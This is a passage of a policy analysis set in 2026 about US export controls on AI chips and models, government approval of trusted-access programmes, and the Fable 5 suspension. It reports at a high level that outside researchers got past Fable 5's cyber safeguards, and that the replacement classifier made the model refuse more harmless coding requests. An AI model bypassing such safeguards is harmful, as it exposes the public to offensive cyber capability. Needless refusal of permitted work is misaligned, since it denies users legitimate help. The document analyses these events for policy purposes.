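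BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury has led much of the trade negotiation with China, so its role suggests that the White House saw remote access as part of that relationship and not just as a technical gap in export law. The rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

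### Whether case-by-case bargaining is still a ranking

The diffusion rule ranked countries openly, so Portugal could see that it was below Spain, object in public and ask what it would take to move up. Under separate deals, each government knows its own terms but may not know what others got or gave, and it has no published ranking to appeal against.

The current system also still has published groups, as the treatment of advanced chips in a few places shows.

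| Buyer's country | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No limit | No licence based on destination |
| Poland | Capped | No licence based on destination |
| Malaysia | Capped | Licence needed, unless the customer is American |
| United Arab Emirates | Capped, with more for approved operators | Licence needed; large allocations by negotiation |
| China | Denial presumed | Denial presumed for the best chips; H200-class chips considered case by case |

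Poland and most of the other European countries that objected in 2025 are clearly better off. Malaysia's position is harder to compare because it no longer has a fixed cap, but BIS also no longer promises its companies favourable review up to a set amount. Bargaining mainly affects countries that need a licence, so it takes place within a ranking that BIS still publishes.

Within that group, deals favour governments with something to offer, such as the Emirates, which have money, energy and land for huge data centres. A poorer country with equally good security may not get a deal. A deal on one subject also doesn't guarantee good treatment on another. Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership* reports that Malaysia and Thailand signed trade agreements with President Trump in October 2025 that covered minerals needed for AI hardware. Thirteen months later, BIS added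 both countries to the licence list.

Case-by-case review would rank countries less if officials judged the data centre and its customers, and treated similar projects alike wherever they were. Comparing applications from different countries with the same number of chips and the same safeguards would test this. But US law keeps individual licence applications confidential, so outsiders can see the deals that presidents announce but not the companies that waited a year or gave up.

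## Export controls on the models themselves

Besides capping chip exports, the diffusion rule would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models because, as Reddie explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), nobody can contain a model's spread once its developer has published it. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the control would have covered fewer models as open ones improved.

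BIS never enforced this control, and the threshold would not have covered much of the next generation of models, which officials were aiming at. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer operations than the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. That count of operations includes the later stages of training, according to an Anthropic colleague whose clarification backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to have used more. The threshold might therefore have covered the two models that later worried the government, but not most of the other models Anthropic released that year.

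A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training gets more efficient. If developers halve the operations needed for a given ability each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take a quarter as many two years later. BIS could have lowered the threshold, but the rule would then have covered more and more ordinary models.

Even a well-chosen threshold would not have restricted hosted access, because foreigners can use a hosted model without its weights being transferred. The government therefore needed another instrument in June 2026, when it wanted to keep foreigners from using two models.

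### Four days on the market

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI developers to show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that he had delayed an earlier version because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, and that the final order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

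Anthropic gave the government a preview of its next model. In the weeks before the launch, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic released the model in two forms on Tuesday 9 June. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. A small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

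At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, and by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) called the order the first export control on specific AI models.

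### Why Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. More time would have helped, but only partly.

Location checks wouldn't have worked because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Two engineers at the same Boston company may both have French passports, use the same network and pay with the same type of bank card. If one is a permanent resident and the other has a work visa, export law lets Anthropic freely serve only the permanent resident. Anthropic would have needed proof of immigration status as well as identity, which few people would expect to give a chatbot.

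Business customers make the problem worse. If a software company in Denver had built Fable 5 into a help service that thousands of other firms used, Anthropic could have seen that company's account but would have had no way to know who was typing.

Even a low error rate would also have let many people through. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If it had checked 100 million of them and wrongly cleared one in a thousand, it would still have served 100,000 people it was supposed to exclude.

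Reddie suggests that shutting the models off completely may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. This explanation is more plausible for Mythos 5, since Anthropic knew its few users by name. But those users were organisations with foreign employees, and they too would have had to screen their staff that evening.

The order may also have made the safeguards harder to fix. Rozenshtein pointed out that some of the researchers best able to fix them were foreign nationals, who could have lost access to the model even under a control on the weights alone.

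The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors can track equipment by serial number. The June episode partly supports this. Anthropic's servers were a better chokepoint than any customs post, since the company withdrew the model worldwide in one evening, but they could not separate Americans from foreigners.

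Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. The law firm HSF Kramer presumes in *License to Model* (2026) that Anthropic made the change to comply with the directive.

### Britain asks for an exemption

The British government spent the weekend after the shutdown lobbying the White House. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wanted an exemption for British nationals and companies. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*).

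In a New York Post story reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), another official called an exemption for any country, even a member of the G7 group of rich democracies, "completely illogical" because the United States was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users everywhere. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* similarly reported that officials expected any relaxation to apply globally.

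Britain had an unusually good case for an exemption. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order's wording covered British testers along with everyone else. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also covered cyber defenders from international partners. An exemption would have made sense if officials were worried about who was using the model, but much less sense if they thought the safeguards were defective, because a criminal could exploit the defect from a British account.

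The European Union also lobbied, and its officials discussed a possible "trusted partner" scheme with the Americans. However, TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reported no commitment from Washington.

### How the models came back

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives also asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They requested answers to twelve questions by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

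On 26 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. He had decided that safeguards were adequate for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he removed the licence requirement for named organisations. More than 100 US organisations regained access, including companies that operate or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

Lutnick's second letter largely solved the nationality problem by exempting foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic itself. An American at an unlisted bank could not use Mythos 5, even though a French engineer at a listed one could. Anthropic only had to check which organisation an account belonged to, much as it already did in its trusted-access programmes.

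Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly for some users. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was still working with the government to widen access for the programme's other partners, American and foreign.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement was more specific. The company promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious bypasses of those safeguards, share threat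 reports before publishing them, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the detailed terms remain undisclosed and that nobody has defined what would count as a breach.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

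The government had good reason to take the report seriously. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards on Fable 5 kept those abilities from the general public. Outside researchers got past some of those safeguards within days of the launch, and officials couldn't know how much further a determined attacker might get.

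David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only when it refused. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

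Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed nothing distinctive about Fable 5. The researchers had got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. If those results are right, people who lost access to Fable 5 could still get the same help from other models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

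Anthropic's tests show what the researchers had obtained, but not what someone might have obtained by developing the technique further. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. The government has not published the evaluation Kessler mentioned, so outsiders can't tell whether it found anything worse than the Amazon report did.

The dispute's outcome suggests that the danger was limited. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests, and said it stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time. However, Fable 5 would also refuse harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre judged both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had supposedly justified the order, to be extraordinarily strong.

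Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that US adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Fable 5 launched. This finding does little to show whether the bypass mattered, because the new classifier could have prevented an increase.

### The legal authority

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

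The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fits the order well. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Commerce could reply that Chinese or Russian agents can easily open accounts through third countries. But they can also open accounts through citizens or permanent residents in the United States, whom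 the order did not restrict.

The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process they believed the emerging-technology law required. Kessler answered that "is informed" letters, unlike licences, don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments. He was describing how BIS uses the letters, which doesn't settle what the law requires.

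### Is hosted access an export?

Commerce could argue that any of three things was the export.

| Possible export | Does a foreign user receive it? | Fit with earlier practice |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No | Good, but a control would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff |
| Particular answers | Yes | Plausible if an answer contains information needed for a controlled item |
| Use of the running model | Yes | Poor, because BIS had treated remote use of software as a service |

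The letter required a licence for the models themselves and treated access through an API as a release of technology. Mayer Brown points out that this departed from the view of remote access that BIS had held since 2009. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access to a technology is not a release by itself, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. An answer from Fable 5 doesn't reveal how the model works either.

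The government's best reply is that access may eventually transfer the technology through distillation. The essay in Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

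That comparison helps but doesn't settle the question, because distilling a frontier model may be far more valuable than reconstructing a program. Still, the risk of distillation could at most justify controls on unusually heavy use. It has little to do with a German hospital that asks Fable 5 to check a few hundred lines of code.

Rozenshtein sees more promise in controlling a model's answers. If an answer contained the information needed to build a controlled cyber weapon, sending it to a foreigner would look much like sending a blueprint. This theory would support a licence requirement for such answers. But to justify a ban on every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards could not reliably stop dangerous answers, which Anthropic disputed.

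Mayer Brown also argues that Congress would not be considering the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had the power to control remote access. That is fairly weak evidence, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already has. BIS's behaviour is stronger evidence, since its November rule on rented chips avoided calling the rental an export.

Hosted access to a model was probably not an export under the rules as BIS had explained them before June 2026. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, before a court could decide. Anthropic, which had taken the Defense Department to court that spring, chose to negotiate instead. That may have restored access to its models sooner, but it left the government's reading of the law in place for future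 disputes.

### An ally policy or a safety recall?

The directive passes the authority test, since a member of the cabinet signed it. Doubts about its legality don't change who gave the command.

It also passes the effect test, mainly because it changed how other governments saw their dependence on US AI. The head of a close ally's government had to ask the White House to restore a commercial service, without success. Axios summed up the message to foreign customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." This effect did not depend on an advantage for American users, who lost the models along with everyone else for the first two weeks. A national difference appeared only on 26 June, when the listed US organisations regained Mythos 5 and foreign cyber defenders did not.

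The test of purpose is harder to apply. The order distinguished Americans from foreigners and cited a regulation about the military intelligence services of hostile countries, and American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. All of this could reflect a judgement about states.

Export law can explain the division better than foreign policy can. It gives Commerce power over what foreigners receive, and Congress has given no agency a general power to recall an unsafe AI model. Just Security suggests that without broader safety regulation, Commerce may have had no option but a private directive like this one. An official who wanted Fable 5 off the market and had only export law would have written much the same letter. If the government also aimed to protect American users, the total shutdown may have suited it better than the order's literal terms.

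The rest of the evidence mostly suggests that the motive was safety. A report about the safeguards prompted the order, and Commerce withdrew the order after Anthropic improved the safeguards. None of the published conditions concerns which countries Anthropic may serve. If Washington had been using the models as leverage, it would have had good reason to ask for something in return when Britain requested an exemption, as it did when the Emirates wanted chips. Instead, officials said that treating one country differently would make no sense.

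The order does not look like part of a harder line on China either. S&P Global, citing CSIS, reported in July that BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, its longest pause since 2008.

Domestic politics is a more serious rival explanation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that each day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. If officials singled out Anthropic because of the earlier quarrel, they may have had a real safety concern but responded more harshly than they would have to another company. That would raise a question of fairness at home, but it would not be a policy towards allies.

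The June directive is therefore best described as a safety recall carried out under an export law, possibly made harsher by a domestic feud. It affected foreign relations in ways that nobody seems to have planned. Commerce could still use the same power for foreign policy later. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. If Commerce sends another such letter and exempts the allies that have offered something in return, that letter will pass the purpose test much more easily.

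## Trusted-access programmes and government approval of users

The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 in late June for organisations it named. Anthropic had been choosing organisations in much the same way since April, and OpenAI had its own programme. Both companies wanted defenders to get models skilled at finding software flaws before attackers got them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By that estimate, participants in Anthropic's programme had a head start of up to a year, and whoever chose them also decided which countries' hospitals, banks and power companies would get it.

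### Admission, monitoring and removal

Anthropic itself picked the first partners for Project Glasswing, its programme for securing widely used software. It looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The organisations that joined in June also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

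The Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic extended to its Mythos models in October, takes applications instead. An organisation proves who it is, describes its security work and provides evidence suited to the level of access it wants. A firm that tests clients' defences by attacking them can show, for example, that it belongs to FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents. For the two higher levels, Anthropic also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

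Approval loosens the cybersecurity safeguards but leaves those for other fields, such as biology, in place. Even approved users may not destroy data on a large scale, extort money or interfere in elections. Automated systems flag suspicious use and people review the flags. If an organisation gives access to more people than its level allows, all its teams lose access until it is back within the limit. An organisation that uses the model to serve outside customers without separate permission can lose its place in the programme.

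OpenAI's Daybreak had two levels by August. Daybreak Blue gives approved users a general-purpose model without some of the usual safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work. On OpenAI's own test of requests for advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95% of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest general model, completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2% through Blue, so Blue access was of little use for that kind of work. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company relies on identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations. Individual users have also needed a hardware security key since September.

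Neither company's published requirements mention nationality. Some are easier to meet in a rich country, where a company is more likely to employ certified testers, but a bank in Lagos could in principle meet them.

### Participants by sector and country

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, all based in the United States. Most are large technology or security companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and CrowdStrike, but they also include the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

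On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in "more than 15 countries", bringing the total to about 200. The new sectors included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new partners supply code that other organisations, including governments, depend on.

Anthropic declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). One anonymous source identified 14 of the countries to the Financial Times, and a TechCrunch story excerpted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the list: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

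None of the 14 is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, Southeast Asia or Eastern Europe. But the list is incomplete, since "more than 15" means at least two countries are missing, and even Britain is not on it. Anthropic said it intended to expand the programme much further geographically.

OpenAI said more about which countries were involved. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, announced access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, and described a growing partnership with Britain. It named no government in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or Southeast Asia. The announcement showed the logos of 28 security and consulting companies, including firms from Britain, France, Israel and Japan, but gave no total number of users.

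Both sets of countries closely resemble the top group in the Biden administration's diffusion rule. That group included all but two of the 14 reported Glasswing countries, India and Switzerland, and all seven countries OpenAI named. The companies may have shared the administration's judgement about which countries to trust, or they may have gone where the large software and infrastructure companies are.

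Israel could help separate these explanations because it has a large cybersecurity industry but was in the diffusion rule's capped middle group. It is not among the reported Glasswing countries, but OpenAI's security partners include Israeli firms. For those partners, expertise seems to have mattered more than the old US ranking of countries. The evidence on Glasswing is too incomplete to say the same of Anthropic.

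Being left out of a programme also hurts some organisations more than others. If an American partner fixes a flaw in Linux, a hospital in Nairobi can benefit by installing the update, even if it isn't in the programme. But Kenya's tax authority gets no such help with software written only for its own use.

Security products can narrow this gap. Since 21 August, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions. The companies in OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* build OpenAI's models into tools and services they sell. A country with no programme members can therefore buy some of the defensive benefit, but it depends on a foreign supplier.

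### The G7 and the first "trusted partners"

Until June, the companies chose their users and consulted the government. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government, among others, before the 2 June expansion. Ten days later, the export-control directive overrode its choices. Techzine reported that some Glasswing participants kept access to an older model, Mythos Preview, which the directive did not explicitly mention. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join but did not benefit from this exception. It got a partnership with OpenAI around the same time.

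The G7 leaders met in France that week. Three unnamed diplomats described a plan to let selected "trusted partners" use advanced American models, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. One of them said representatives of several countries had discussed wider access with US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, around a dinner on 15 June. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with allies.

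Another diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The choice matters a great deal for foreign policy. If Germany were a trusted partner, a German hospital might qualify because of its government's standing in Washington. A hospital that was itself a partner could qualify on its own security record, even if the German and US governments were quarrelling.

Two days after the dinner, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum on testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the closed meeting produced no binding commitments.

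The organisations Lutnick cleared as "trusted partners" in his letter of 26 June were American. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to "ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", so the department explained its decision at least partly in terms of national advantage. When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, Mythos 5 remained confined to approved US organisations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

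### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6, a general-purpose model, to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model to about 20 companies instead. Altman wrote publicly that this was "at the request of the US government" and called it bad news. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its single unnamed source said the request came from two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and science policy respectively. OpenAI had said four days earlier that it was working with both offices on the June executive order.

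It is less clear who chose the 20 companies. OpenAI described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. Even if officials only received the names, they could have objected to a company before the launch.

OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the restriction lasted about two weeks.

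The episode passes the authority test, because OpenAI says it changed its plans at the government's request. Whether it was foreign policy depends mainly on how officials and OpenAI chose the companies. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the launch by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, said the model appeared to be limited to US companies. If foreign applicants with equally good security were turned away, the preview sorted users by country. But if OpenAI started with 20 large customers it knew well, most would probably have been American anyway.

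### Gold Eagle

On 14 July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to help public and private organisations find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. A senior official speaking anonymously said the clearinghouse would use closed models, including Mythos, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic has said it supports the effort.

Three days later, CNBC reported that the government had begun deciding who could use the newest models. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) relays the report and says that Glasswing and Daybreak partners now needed government approval, a requirement she connects to Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary. The report of an approval requirement rests on CNBC's two unnamed sources.

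The published legal basis for Gold Eagle doesn't obviously support such a requirement. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, treats the clearinghouse as separate from the executive order's framework for access to frontier models. The order's cyber defence provisions widen access, although for American organisations. They direct agencies to help others get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate, and mention rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users.

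Officials could still have used Gold Eagle to influence the companies' lists informally. A company that supplies the clearinghouse and has just seen Anthropic lose two products might ask officials about a new customer even if no rule required it to.

On 21 August, Anthropic said it was expanding Mythos access through Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government". It did not say whether those partners could reject an applicant.

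### The unpublished framework for new models

The executive order of 2 June also called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. An official said in early August that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the order ruled out mandatory licensing.

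The order outlines the process. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that national security agencies build a benchmark to measure models' hacking abilities, and a developer can then ask whether its unreleased model is powerful enough to fall under the framework. If it is, the developer can offer the government the 30-day preview. The framework must also address confidentiality, protection against insiders and the developer's intellectual property.

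The benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't use it to tell which models the framework covers. The framework might cover a general-purpose assistant that is also good at hacking, but not a specialised model in another field. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed people who said that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

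It was still not public on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal affairs site Lawfare. He listed open questions about which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In August, Axios had asked whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner" with early access. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not answer.

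The framework might give US agencies early access and leave developers free to offer the same to Britain or Japan, or it might require Washington's consent before they do. It might also make the 30 days exclusive to US agencies, which is how *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets the order. American agencies could then spend up to a month using a new model to look for flaws in foreign systems before the countries that run those systems had access to it. That would pass the effect test even if the model were later released worldwide.

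Conner argues from the order of events that "voluntary" is a misnomer. Commerce cut off Anthropic's models on 12 June, and OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the cutoff an implicit threat behind later requests. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in June, so the view isn't confined to the administration's political opponents.

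The evidence doesn't quite show that this is a licensing system. OpenAI did what the government asked, but no company has publicly refused such a request under the new framework and suffered for it. Anthropic's case predates the framework and, according to the government, involved a specific defect. In a true licensing system, applicants would also know what they had to do to get a licence, but Tech Policy Press reports that the government has not published its criteria for choosing approved organisations. A foreign company that doesn't get access therefore can't tell whether to improve its security, ask its government to lobby Washington or give up.

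Much of what is known about government approval comes from people whom reporters did not name.

| Subject | What companies or the government have said publicly | What rests on unnamed people |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing in June | New partners are in more than 15 countries | The names of 14 countries |
| G7 talks | The White House was in contact with allies about its concerns | A plan for "trusted partners" that could include countries |
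| GPT-5.6 | The government asked for a limited launch and received the participants' names | Which White House offices asked |
| Glasswing and Daybreak in July | Participation is voluntary | Partners need government approval |
| Framework for new models | The June order sets out its purpose and the 30-day limit | The White House decided not to publish it |

### The White House Accord and the position in December

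On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so the accord isn't limited to future machines that surpass people. Its commitments are voluntary, like the framework.

The accord's deadlines were set on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

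These deadlines concern how a company manages its own models, while the framework concerns when the government sees a new model and who else gets it early. The two could overlap if the January standards cover admission to restricted models. An auditor could then check whether a company treats similar applicants from different countries alike. Otherwise, a company could turn away every applicant from Africa and still pass its audit.

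By early December, Congress had passed none of the bills that would give the government formal power over model releases, so access still depended on company programmes, export law and voluntary arrangements. Vetted organisations could apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic publicly gives the US government a role in that process only in the review for Specialized Access, the highest level. In late June, the commerce secretary had personally approved a list of more than 100 organisations. The government's visible role had shrunk considerably since then, although the framework may also give it a role that outsiders can't see.

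### When a customer list favours states

A customer list can include more organisations from some countries than others even if nobody involved prefers those countries. Anthropic looked for organisations whose failure would harm the most people, and many of the companies that write the world's most widely used software are American. A programme that accepted the 200 most important software suppliers would probably include few from Africa.

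The list favours some states over others if applicants with equal security and equally important work get different decisions because of their country. This happened in late June, when an American utility could be on Lutnick's list but an equally well-protected Canadian one that had joined Glasswing earlier that month had to wait. The list therefore passes the authority test and sorts users by state. Its purpose is harder to establish, because Lutnick was using export law, which applies only to foreigners, and he may have started with the organisations he could clear most quickly.

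OpenAI's government partnerships come closer to deliberate foreign policy by a company. Its announcement names countries as partners. This fits its principles for national security work, which take a government's alliances into account. A Brazilian agency with good security could still lack access because OpenAI had no partnership with its government. OpenAI might answer that it signed first with the governments that asked first. The order in which governments applied, and any refusals, would show whether that was true.

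Specialized Access raises a different problem. It is meant for teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft controls and interbank payment networks. Suppose France's grid operator applies. It has to show that it is allowed to test the grid and explain what it can't do with the next lower level of access. Anthropic then reviews the application together with the US government. American officials may learn which parts of the French grid its engineers want to attack, and they help decide whether those engineers get the best tool. Even if France were a favoured ally at every stage, it could still have to give another government a say in a decision about its own infrastructure.

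## Whether the allocations can last

France's grid operator might let American officials review its application this year and still start looking for a supplier that doesn't involve them. One customer doing this wouldn't matter much, but the American programmes would lose influence if many favoured customers did.

An allocation of chips or models is stable if excluded users can't get round it, included users don't leave it and those who set it don't keep changing it. No allocation is perfectly stable, because some chips and accounts will always reach excluded users. How many reach them, how late and at what cost matters more than whether any do.

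### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because there are no public records of smuggled sales. The think tank's middle estimate was 140,000, nearly three times what the diffusion rule would have let a country like Poland buy over three years.

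In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. Fortune called it a $2.5 billion scandal. At about $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that sum would buy more than 60,000 chips, although some of the servers may never have reached China.

Those are large numbers, but smuggled chips are less useful than legal ones. They tend to arrive in batches and without the manufacturer's support, while training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips working together in one place. Smuggling has probably helped Chinese developers run experiments and serve customers more than it has helped them match the biggest American training runs.

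### Resold accounts

Getting around restrictions on hosted models costs less. A congressional report described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found vendors openly selling access to Claude on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, for a fraction of the official price. The top listings showed 50,000 transactions. Other resellers served large organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two of China's leading universities.

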